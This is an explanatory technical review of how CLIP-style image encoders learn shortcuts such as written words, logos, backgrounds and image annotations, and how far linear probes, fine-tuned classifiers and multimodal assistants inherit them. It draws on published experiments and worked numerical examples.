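# Inheritance of image-encoder shortcuts by linear probes, fine-tuned classifiers and multimodal assistants

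## What is a shortcut in an image encoder, and what would it mean to inherit one?

An image encoder is the part of a vision system that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers) for later parts of the system to use. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so developers often start from an existing one. One of the most widely used is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Many image classifiers, object detectors and chatbots that accept photographs build on CLIP or on encoders in the same family.

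If a reused encoder responds to the wrong part of an image, every system built on it may do the same. CLIP's best-known weakness is that a word written on an object can affect its output more than the object does, and researchers have found related problems with logos and backgrounds. It is harder to establish whether a particular system inherited such a weakness from its encoder, because the system can fail on the same images for reasons unrelated to the encoder.

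### How CLIP matches images with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Its image encoder turns a picture into a single vector, the pooled embedding, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training the two encoders together pulls the vectors of a true pair towards the same direction and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Cosine similarity measures how well two vectors agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

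Training proceeds in batches of *N* image–caption pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. The true pairs are then the cases where *i* = *j*, and training minimises the loss

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for image *i* from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks the right image for caption *i*. Training also adjusts the temperature τ. A smaller τ makes slight differences in similarity count more. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model has to pick each image's caption over 32,767 others.

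*Generative Models* (2026) notes that the only supervision in this loss is which image belongs with which text. Any property of an image that helps to identify its caption will therefore lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the main object.

Once trained, CLIP can label images with no further training, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector $w_i$. For an image with vector *x*, Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, write the probability of label *i* among *n* candidates as

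$$
p(y=i \mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(w_i,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\cos(w_j,x)/\tau}}
$$

CLIP assigns the image the label whose caption lies closest to it. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues point out that a zero-shot classifier is mathematically a linear classifier: it scores each label by a weighted sum of the image vector's entries, with weights that come from the text encoder rather than from labelled images.

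### The apple labelled "iPod"

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, stuck handwritten labels with false names on household objects and recorded how CLIP classified the photographs. Their best-known example is a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod". *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the AutoGluon machine-learning library, repeats the test on the same photographs with six candidate classes. For the bare apple, CLIP assigns a probability of 99.9% to "Granny Smith" and 0.1% to "iPod". With the label attached, "Granny Smith" falls to 2.4% and "iPod" rises to 97.6%.

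A small difference in cosine similarity is enough to produce these percentages. Radford and colleagues let the temperature multiply similarities by at most 100, and at that limit a split of 97.6% to 2.4% corresponds to a gap of less than 0.04 between two cosine similarities. The classifier also had to choose among six names, none of which described an apple with a piece of paper on it. The example therefore shows that a written word can change the classifier's decision, but not that the embedding no longer represents the apple.

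Goh and colleagues used the term "typographic attack" for placing misleading text in an image so that the model reports the word instead of the object. They printed a short text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, changing roughly 7 to 8% of the pixels, and counted a success when the target class became the most likely one. With the word "trash", the classifier labelled 95.4% of the images as waste containers, and with "shark", it labelled 62.2% as great white sharks. The team had searched for texts that worked well, so these rates don't apply to arbitrary words. They used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's outputs rather than a zero-shot classifier, so the result is an early sign that the weakness reaches beyond CLIP's own way of labelling images.

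Two of the other successful texts do not contain the name of their target. "Meow" produced the label "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases, and a string of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. Goh and colleagues attribute this to what they call multimodal neurons, units in the network that respond to one concept across photographs, drawings and writing. One such unit responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another, according to OpenAI's account of the research, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. A classifier that relies on this unit to identify piggy banks cannot use it alone to distinguish them from dollar signs.

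### Shortcuts and the Clever Hans effect

The word on the apple is a shortcut: a cue that often goes with the right answer in training data but does not make the answer right. The core feature is the evidence that does make it right, here the shape and surface of the fruit. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which calls core features "intended" features, illustrates the difference with a small experiment. The researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance.

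An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because shape, position and even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) predict the label equally well as long as the test images follow the same pattern as the training images. Finding out which cue a model relies on requires images in which the cues predict different labels, such as a cow on a beach for a model that may have learned to look for grass.

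Researchers often call a right answer for the wrong reason a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. The horse was picking up tiny signals from its handler and the audience, as *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* recounts. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in an image classifier trained on a popular dataset. About a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

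An encoder on its own doesn't classify images, so it is less obvious what a wrong reason would be. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, look at similarity instead. An encoder may correctly give two images similar vectors, but because of something irrelevant that the images share. The researchers compared two photographs of garbage trucks, using a method that breaks a similarity score down into contributions from pairs of image regions. In CLIP, a textual logo in the lower left corner supported the similarity. In SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images without captions, the similarity came from the trucks themselves.

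### Why captions reward words, logos and faces

CLIP is sensitive to writing because writing helps it match images with captions during training. A photograph of a shop front, for example, is easier to match if the name above the door helps to identify the shop, as is a photograph of a box with a brand on it. Goh and colleagues make a similar argument about people. Someone captioning a picture taken in a stadium needs to know the sport and perhaps the players, and a picture of a politician giving a speech is hard to caption without knowing who is speaking. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise say that CLIP emphasizes text and faces because such identifying features often help match images with text.

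The garbage truck result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because CLIP was also trained on different images from the other two encoders. Encoders trained without captions can learn shortcuts too. When Kauffmann and colleagues compared pictures of fish, all three encoders responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the researchers attribute this to training on crops of the same photograph, where a person in the centre is enough to match two crops.

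A cue is therefore a shortcut only relative to a task. The word on the apple's label is good evidence when the task is to match the picture to a caption. It becomes a shortcut when someone uses the same encoder to identify the object, and it would be the core feature again if the task were to read the label. An encoder that did not respond to text at all would be worse at some of the tasks people want it for.

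An embedding can contain a cue without a later decision depending on it. In *Dyslexify* (2025), researchers printed a false class name at a random place on each image, then trained linear classifiers to recover the word from each layer of several CLIP models. At the final layer, accuracy exceeded 99% for every model. The word is therefore readily available to any system that uses the embedding, but this result does not show that the system will rely on it.

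### Three systems built on one encoder

The simplest system is a linear probe. The developer runs labelled images through the encoder and trains a linear classifier on the outputs, without changing the encoder's weights. The classifier learns a set of weights and a constant for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A probe cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded, but it can learn from the labelled images how much weight to give the information that remains. Zero-shot classification is also linear, but it does not learn from labelled images in this way. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, classifiers trained on labelled images were 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than zero-shot classification.

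A fine-tuned classifier also starts from the pretrained encoder with a new classification layer on top, but training changes the encoder's weights as well as the new layer's. The fine-tuned encoder may respond to a written word less or more than the original did, depending on the new data and on how far training moves the weights. A shortcut in CLIP is therefore weaker evidence of how a fine-tuned classifier will behave than of how a probe will.

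In a multimodal assistant, a small network called a projector converts the encoder's outputs into inputs for a language model, which then answers the user's question. Many assistants pass on patch tokens, one vector for each small square of the image, instead of the pooled embedding used for zero-shot classification. The language model has already been trained separately, and developers usually train the combined system further on questions and answers about images. A preference for written words could therefore arise or be corrected at several points.

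### Inheritance as a testable claim

The idea that these systems inherit CLIP's faults dates back to the first studies of them. In 2021 OpenAI predicted that CLIP's biases and associations would probably remain in a system "whether fine-tuned or used zero-shot". A downstream system inherits a shortcut if it relies on a cue because its encoder does, so that changing the encoder's response to the cue changes the system's response. Evidence for this comes in three grades.

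The weakest is shared failure, where the encoder and the system built on it both respond to the cue. Azuma and Matsui, for example, found that printed words mislead CLIP and also RegionCLIP, an object detector built on it. This finding is compatible with inheritance, but the result would be the same if the two systems had acquired the weakness separately.

Matched failure is more informative because it is less likely to be a coincidence. Failures match when the two systems go wrong on the same images, or when systems built on several encoders rank in the same order as the encoders in how easily they are misled. Still, large print over a small object may mislead almost any system, and encoders that differ in their sensitivity to text usually differ in size and training data too.

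The strongest grade is an encoder intervention, in which a researcher changes only the encoder and observes whether the downstream failure changes. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with a linear classifier for eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every image. They then removed the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy returned to 85.0% on the images with logos and barely changed on the original images, at 85.2%. The 4.5-point loss was modest, but this result ties it to the encoder's response to text.

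Interventions of this kind are important because there are two rival explanations. One is that the downstream data contain the same correlation, so the system would have learned the shortcut with any encoder. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a case in a pretrained network they had fine-tuned. They had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network learned to treat the blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and the researchers traced the problem to fine-tuning.

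One way to check for this is to train on the same data with different encoders. In the truck experiment, the added logo lowered the score of the classifier built on SimCLR by only 0.3 points and did not lower the score of the one built on Barlow Twins, so the truck images alone cannot explain the drop with CLIP. In other cases, the encoder may supply the cue while the labelled images teach the classifier to rely on it. For example, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings to recognise skin lesions can amplify hidden shortcuts, and that classifiers made from text prompts are more robust to correlations specific to one dataset.

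The other rival explanation, which applies only to multimodal assistants, is that the language model may add its own preference for text. An assistant could receive good evidence of both the apple and the word "iPod" and still answer with the word. If so, a less text-sensitive encoder might help by keeping the word from reaching the language model, even though the language model made the faulty choice. Researchers therefore also need to vary the language model and the question while keeping the encoder fixed. The same comparison helps them avoid the opposite mistake of concluding that the encoder has no shortcut, since a capable language model may compensate for one that is still present in the encoder's output.

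## Does a linear probe on frozen features take over the encoder's shortcuts?

Linear probes on CLIP often use shortcuts, although a probe learns how to weight the encoder's output and could in principle ignore a shortcut and use only the core feature. Both the encoder and the labelled images contribute to this, and a small numerical example helps separate their effects.

### Why a probe uses a cue it could ignore

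Suppose an encoder reduces each image to two numbers, and the task is to predict a label *y* that is +1 for half of the images and −1 for the rest. The first number is a core feature, *c* = *y* + noise, where the noise is standard normal. The second is a shortcut, *s* = *kt*, where *t* is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of the training images, and *k* sets how strongly the encoder expresses the shortcut. A developer fits a linear probe by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the probe's score and *y*. The sign of the score is the predicted label.

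Write the score as *ac* + *bt*, so that the weight on *s* itself is *b*/*k*. The best weights satisfy

$$
2a+0.8b=1, \qquad 0.8a+b=0.8
$$

The 2 is the average of *c*², and 0.8 is the average of both *ty* and *ct*, because *t* agrees with the label 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time. The solution is *a* = 0.265 and *b* = 0.588 for any value of *k*. If the encoder made the shortcut three times as strong, the probe would divide its weight on the shortcut by three and make the same predictions.

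This probe is right 91% of the time on new data like the training set, compared with 84% for a probe that uses *c* alone, so the shortcut improves accuracy as long as the correlation holds. Where *t* contradicts the label, accuracy falls to 11%, because the core feature outweighs the shortcut only when noise pushes it unusually far in the right direction. The probe relies on the shortcut because of the correlation in the labelled images. If *t* had agreed with the label in just half of the training images, *b* would have been zero for every *k*.

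The encoder matters more when the developer penalises large weights, a common way to keep a probe from fitting noise. A ridge penalty of 1 adds the sum of the squared weights, *a*² + (*b*/*k*)², to the mean squared error. This gives a strongly expressed shortcut an advantage, because a small weight on it has a large effect on the score.

| Probe | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy where the shortcut contradicts the label |
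|---|---|---|
| Core feature only, no penalty | 84% | 84% |
| Both features, no penalty, any *k* | 91% | 11% |
| Both features, penalty of 1, *k* = 1 | 93% | 43% |
| Both features, penalty of 1, *k* = 3 | 90% | 0.8% |

The last two rows use the same labels and fitting procedure and differ only in the encoder. Amplifying the shortcut from *k* = 1 to *k* = 3 removes almost all of the accuracy on contradicting cases. Accuracy on an ordinary test set would change by only three percentage points.

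*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) draws a similar distinction between a cue's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) and its availability (how easily a model can pick it up). According to its theory, a bias towards available cues is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs), but not in a linear model. This agrees with the result for the unpenalised probe, where *k* made no difference.

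In the example, each cue has its own number, but real encoders do not always separate cues. One unit in CLIP, for instance, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. Suppose the encoder supplies only the sum *c* + *kt*, where *t* stands for a written word. The training images contain no writing, so *t* is always zero, and the probe learns to give the sum a positive weight and reaches 84% accuracy. If someone then adds a misleading word to every image, accuracy falls to 50% at *k* = 1 and 2% at *k* = 3. The labelled images contained no misleading correlation, so the failure comes from the way the encoder mixes the cues. This mixing may help explain why typographic attacks worked so well on Goh and colleagues' ImageNet probe.

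### Tracing a similarity back to regions of two images

Kauffmann and colleagues, whose truck experiment gave an early example of inheritance, investigated whether flaws in how an encoder measures image similarity carry over to the classifiers built on it. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2024. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute to which most of the team belongs, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published it.

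Similarities matter to a probe because of how it forms its predictions. In the preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues show this for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. If Φ(*x*) is the encoder's vector for image *x*, the classifier's score is

$$
f(x)=w^{\top}\Phi(x)+\theta=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\Phi(x_i)^{\top}\Phi(x)+\theta
$$

where the $x_i$ are the training images and training sets the numbers $\alpha_i$ and θ. The score is thus a weighted sum of the new image's similarities to the training images. If two images are similar mainly because both contain writing, the writing can affect the prediction through these terms. It does not have to, because some of the $\alpha_i$ are positive and others negative, and the effects of the writing may cancel out.

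To find out what a similarity depends on, the team used a method called BiLRP. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a single output of a network. LRP starts from the value of that output and works backwards, dividing the value at each layer among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP applies LRP to every entry of both image vectors and multiplies the results. If $R_{ik}$ is the part of entry *k* that LRP assigns to region *i* of the first image, and $R'_{jk}$ is the part it assigns to region *j* of the second, then the pair of regions contributes

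$$
B_{ij}=\sum_k R_{ik}R'_{jk}
$$

Suppose one entry is 3 for one truck photograph and 4 for another, so that it adds 3 × 4 = 12 to their similarity. LRP might assign 2 of the 3 to a logo in the first photograph, 3 of the 4 to a logo in the second, and the rest to the trucks. The two logos then account for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 12, and the two trucks for 1 × 1 = 1. The remaining 5 comes from pairing the logo in each photograph with the truck in the other. Summing these contributions over all entries gives a map of the region pairs that make the two images similar.

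BiLRP's main attraction is that it needs no prior guess about which cue to look for. But its maps depend on the chosen rules for dividing up values, and Kauffmann and colleagues show only selected examples. The maps are therefore best treated as hypotheses, which the team then tested by measuring accuracy.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The team trained linear classifiers for eight ImageNet truck classes and sixteen fish classes, using four ResNet-50 encoders (CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised network). The supervised network had an advantage on these classes because it had learned from ImageNet's labels. For the trucks, the researchers compared the original test images with copies carrying a logo like the one in some of ImageNet's garbage truck photographs. For the fish, they used an object detector to separate images with people from images without.

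| Encoder | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on every image | Fish: original | Fish: images with people | Fish: images without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The test used 400 truck images, so CLIP's loss of 4.5 points amounts to 18 images. With the logo present, 55.1% of the CLIP probe's errors (about 43 of 78) came from labelling other trucks as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. A probe that had learned to treat the logo as a sign of a garbage truck would make this kind of error.

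In the worked example's terms, the correlation between logos and garbage trucks was the same for all four probes, but *k* was large only for CLIP. A plot of the embeddings supports this reading, because images with and without the logo formed separate clusters only in CLIP's embeddings.

The repair to CLIP tests this explanation. The researchers removed text-responsive feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a particular pattern occurs. Removing one map raised accuracy on the logo images from 80.5% to 83.8%, removing two raised it to 84.0%, and removing five or ten raised it to 85.0%. With up to ten maps removed, accuracy on the original images stayed between 84.8% and 85.2%. Removing twenty reduced accuracy to 81.2% on both sets, which suggests that some of those maps held information the classifier needed.

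The labelled photographs, the kind of classifier and the test images all stayed the same, so this intervention is evidence that the loss depended on the encoder. The loss probably depended on the labelled photographs too, since they can explain why so many of the errors were garbage trucks in particular.

Kauffmann and colleagues do not say clearly whether they retrained the classifier after editing the encoder, though they describe the method as leaving the downstream training procedure untouched. They report no comparison with removing the same number of maps at random, which would help to confirm that the response to text was responsible. Accuracies also differ slightly between the supplement's text and its tables (for CLIP on the original trucks, 86.6% in the text and 85.0% in the tables), so differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

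The fish results are harder to interpret because all four classifiers lost accuracy both on images with people and on images without them. Both accuracies can be below the overall accuracy because the researchers reweighted the classes in the images with people so that the presence of a person no longer helped to predict the species. Only Barlow Twins did much worse with people than without. CLIP and the supervised network did worse on the images without people, so their drop on images with people is weak evidence of a shortcut.

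In ImageNet, people appear most often with six of the sixteen kinds of fish, such as tench and coho salmon, which anglers like to hold up for the camera. When the SimCLR and Barlow Twins probes misclassified an image with people in it, they chose one of these six classes more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to encoders that represent people strongly and fish weakly, so the classifier relies on the link between people and certain species. They did not edit any encoder to reduce its response to people, so the fish experiment lacks the intervention that makes the truck result convincing.

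### A COVID-19 classifier that reads annotations

The same study includes a medical example, where a shortcut could do more harm. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a support vector machine to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using frozen features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they combined two collections of X-rays. The larger one, a uniform set from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), predated the pandemic and contained only negative cases. The smaller one, a public set on GitHub drawn from many sources, contained both positive and negative cases.

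The classifier had a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6% (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative cases) and a false positive rate of 14%. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy fell to 75.2% and the false positive rate rose to 40%, while it labeled every NIH image correctly. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive X-rays to text-like annotations on the images. LRP maps of the classifier also highlighted annotations, which tended to be in the upper right corner for negative cases. The researchers suggest that the classifier often mistook GitHub negatives for positives because they lacked the marks typical of NIH negatives.

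The test set had only 140 images. Of the 70 negatives, 25 came from GitHub and 45 from NIH. The 40% false positive rate on the GitHub negatives represents ten images, which account for the entire 14% rate on the full test set. With so few images, the true rate on similar GitHub negatives could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. The classifier made no mistakes on the NIH negatives, and this difference is too large to attribute to chance.

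A more serious problem is that an image's source largely predicts its diagnosis in the probe's own training data. All 2,552 NIH training images were negative, while 272 of the 440 GitHub images were positive. A rule that ignored the lungs and labelled every GitHub image as positive would be right on 94% of the training images. On the test set, its class-balanced accuracy would be 82%, not far below the classifier's 88.6%. The rule would score only 50% on the GitHub images, so the classifier must have learned something beyond the source, but much of its accuracy could still come from telling the two collections apart.

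Kauffmann and colleagues present the case as inheritance from PubMedCLIP. The annotations influence PubMedCLIP's similarities, and the classifier appears to use them. However, another encoder trained on the same data might have led to the same failure, and the researchers report neither a comparison encoder nor a repair for the X-rays. The evidence in the medical case is therefore a shared failure, with some support from the maps, while the truck case is supported by an intervention.

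### Probes compared with zero-shot CLIP

Another way to separate the encoder's effect from that of the labelled images is to keep the encoder fixed and change the source of the classifier's weights. Zero-shot classification takes the weights from captions, while a probe learns them from labelled images. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two on several CLIP models. Both classifiers used the same pooled embedding, so any difference between them must come from the weights.

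The researchers searched for images that a CLIP model confidently assigned to the wrong ImageNet class because of an unexpected cue. Of the failures they found, 76 involved words with several meanings, 78 compound nouns, 21 text in the image and 57 spurious correlations. For each failure, they measured how often a classifier scored a true member of the class above one of the misleading images.

The linear classifiers did worse than zero-shot CLIP on spurious correlations and better on text in the image. The worked example suggests that a probe can learn from ImageNet's labelled images which backgrounds go with which labels, information that captions don't contain. Printed class names are probably rare in ImageNet photographs, so training is unlikely to give them extra weight in a probe, while a zero-shot classifier compares the image directly with the encoded class name. A probe can therefore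 be less sensitive than zero-shot CLIP to one of the encoder's shortcuts and more sensitive to another.

However, the choice of examples biased the comparison. The researchers chose the text examples by searching for images that misled zero-shot CLIP, which puts zero-shot classification at a disadvantage. The spurious correlations include 50 from an earlier catalogue of harmful cues in ImageNet, the dataset used to train the linear classifiers, so those examples may instead put the linear classifiers at a disadvantage. The classifiers were also linear regressions trained on embeddings of ImageNet's test images, about 50 per class, and a probe with more training data might behave differently. Better captions helped zero-shot CLIP on images containing text but made no measurable difference on spurious correlations.

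In a medical case study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions, to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. An analysis of the embeddings suggested that the probe treated a red background as evidence against melanoma. When they made the test images redder, accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

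They then estimated the direction in the embedding that corresponds to redness and added random amounts of it to the training embeddings, which weakened the link between redness and the label. After retraining, reddening the test images in the same way lowered the probe's accuracy on melanoma by about 5 points instead of about 21. The encoder still represented redness as before, so the improvement came from the probe's new weights. However, the researchers reddened the whole image, including the lesion, and a lesion's colour can be legitimate evidence, so part of the original drop may reflect a change in the core feature.

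### Retraining on balanced images

The melanoma result raises the possibility that the encoder is often good enough and that better training data for the last layer would solve the problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) make the best-known case for this view in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a whole network in the usual way, then replace its final linear layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

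One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. The test images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the group where the classifier does worst, rose from 74.9% to 92.9% with the new last layer. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset, because the shortcut had improved accuracy on the common cases.

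Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether the core feature had survived. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds even though the background was enough to classify every training image. But a new last layer could not fully recover the core feature in a harder test, where the shortcut was a simple handwritten digit, the core feature was a small photograph of a car or truck, and the two always agreed in training.

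The balance of the data matters more than the retraining. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why a new last layer sometimes helped even when the new data still contained the correlation (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025). They found no improvement when the new data had the same mix of groups as the original training set, and large gains when the mix was better balanced. This fits the worked example, whose probe gives the shortcut no weight once the correlation is gone.

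These experiments used networks already trained on the task, which could have taught them the core feature. A frozen CLIP encoder has had no such training, so it needs a separate test. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) kept CLIP's encoders frozen and trained only the projection layer that produces the final embedding. In the vision transformer version of CLIP, this layer is a linear map, so the set-up is close to a linear probe. The paper compared ordinary training with balanced retraining on four datasets.

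| Dataset and shortcut | Ordinary training: worst group | Ordinary training: average | Balanced retraining: worst group | Balanced retraining: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 97.6% | 89.7% | 97.8% |
| CelebA (gender) | 23.3% | 94.3% | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs (indoor or outdoor setting) | 89.2% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays (race and gender) | 14.1% | 90.5% | 68.1% | 76.6% |

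On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the failure disappeared without changing the frozen encoder. Its features already contained the information about the birds and the hair, but ordinary training had given that information too little weight. In a plot by You and colleagues, CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds separated more clearly by background than by type of bird. Such plots show the largest differences between embeddings, but a classifier can also use differences too small to stand out. The same caution applies to Kauffmann and colleagues' plot of trucks with and without logos.

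Two other studies suggest that background and object are at least partly separable in CLIP's embeddings. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits each embedding into 50 components and removes those related to the background, which improved zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *HSFM* (2026) alters the embeddings of training images before fitting a linear classifier on CLIP features. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on a version of CelebA with a stronger correlation. When the researchers used an image generator to turn the altered embeddings back into pictures, waterbirds that had been over water appeared over land, so the method had in effect supplied the combinations missing from the training set.

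The encoder accounts for some of the limits of balanced retraining. You et al. repeated their comparison with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Balanced retraining again helped on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy reached only 73.2%, compared with 89.7% for the larger vision transformer. The labelled data were the same, so the difference presumably reflects how well each model represents the birds and how much of that representation its trainable layer can use. On the chest X-rays, even the vision transformer reached only 68.1% for the worst group and lost 14 points of average accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, likewise found that on realistic medical data the method can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

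The method also requires the developer to know about the shortcut, such as annotations on X-rays, and to label enough images to balance the training data for it. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the encoder instead, because otherwise every developer who builds on it has to find and fix the same problem. Their truck experiment shows that this can work when a few feature maps carry most of the unwanted response. Correcting the encoder is less practical when other tasks need the cue, as they often need text.

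Balancing is least likely to help when the encoder mixes the shortcut with the core feature, as in the version of the worked example where the probe receives only their sum. A probe that uses this sum to recognise the object also gives weight to the word, however well balanced the labelled images are. To remove this dependence, the developer has to give the probe other features or change the encoder.

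## Does fine-tuning the encoder remove its shortcuts?

Fine-tuning can remove a shortcut that a probe cannot avoid, because it changes how the encoder itself responds to an image. It works best when the cue appears in the new training images but does not predict their labels. If the cue is missing from those images, much of the encoder's response to it can remain. If the cue predicts the label, fine-tuning can strengthen the response or create a new one.

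### What the gradient can and cannot change

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a network simple enough to treat exactly. The input *x* is a list of numbers, the encoder is a matrix *B*, and a linear classifier *v* turns the encoder's output *Bx* into a score. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained *B* and adjusts both *B* and *v* to reduce the squared error on the training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

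$$
L=\sum_i\left(v^{\top}Bx_i-y_i\right)^2, \qquad \nabla_B L=2\sum_i\left(v^{\top}Bx_i-y_i\right)v\,x_i^{\top}
$$

Each training step moves *B* against this gradient. Let *u* be a cue that is absent from the training inputs, in the sense that it is perpendicular to all of them, so that $x_i^{\top}u=0$. Then

$$
(\nabla_B L)\,u=2\sum_i\left(v^{\top}Bx_i-y_i\right)v\,(x_i^{\top}u)=0
$$

No training step changes *Bu*, the encoder's response to the cue. Training does change *v*, so the whole system's response, $v^{\top}Bu$, can still change.

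To see how much difference this makes, suppose an image consists of two uncorrelated numbers, *c* for the object and *t* for a written word, and the encoder outputs only their sum. This is the mixed case, which balanced data could not repair for a probe. The system has to predict *c*, and *v* starts at zero. The table gives the trained system's weights on the object and the word, assuming that training steps are small and that *c* and *t* have equal average size.

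| Training images | Encoder | Weight on object | Weight on word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writing | Frozen | 1 | 1 |
| No writing | Fine-tuned | 1 | 0.79 |
| Words unrelated to the label | Frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Words unrelated to the label | Fine-tuned | 1 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on images without writing strengthens the encoder's response to the object but doesn't change its response to a written word, so the word loses only a fifth of its influence. If the training images contain random words, fine-tuning removes the encoder's response to them. A linear probe can only reduce the weights on the object and the word together.

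Deep networks follow this pattern loosely. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on animal photographs and tested it on other types of the same animals, for example training on black bears and testing on polar bears. The features of the training types moved by 0.0188 on average. Those of the unseen types moved less, as the theory predicts, but the difference was small: they moved by 0.0167, or 89% as far, probably because different photographs share edges, colours and textures. A written word also shares edges and curves with pictures that contain no writing, so fine-tuning may change the response to it even if no training image contains text. The linear result is therefore a reason to expect part of a shortcut to survive, but it can't be used to predict how much.

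Fine-tuning can also make an encoder less useful on unfamiliar images, because it changes the features of images like the training set more than those of other images, and the new classifier learns to use the changed features. Over ten tests on images unlike the training set, fine-tuned networks averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probes 66.2%, although fine-tuning did better on familiar images (85.1% against 82.9%). When a CLIP model was fine-tuned on ImageNet, it scored 18 points lower than a linear probe on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning changed the features much less and raised the average on the ten tests to 68.9%. These tests did not isolate any particular shortcut, so they measure the accuracy lost through fine-tuning rather than whether shortcuts are inherited.

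### Planting a cue in the encoder

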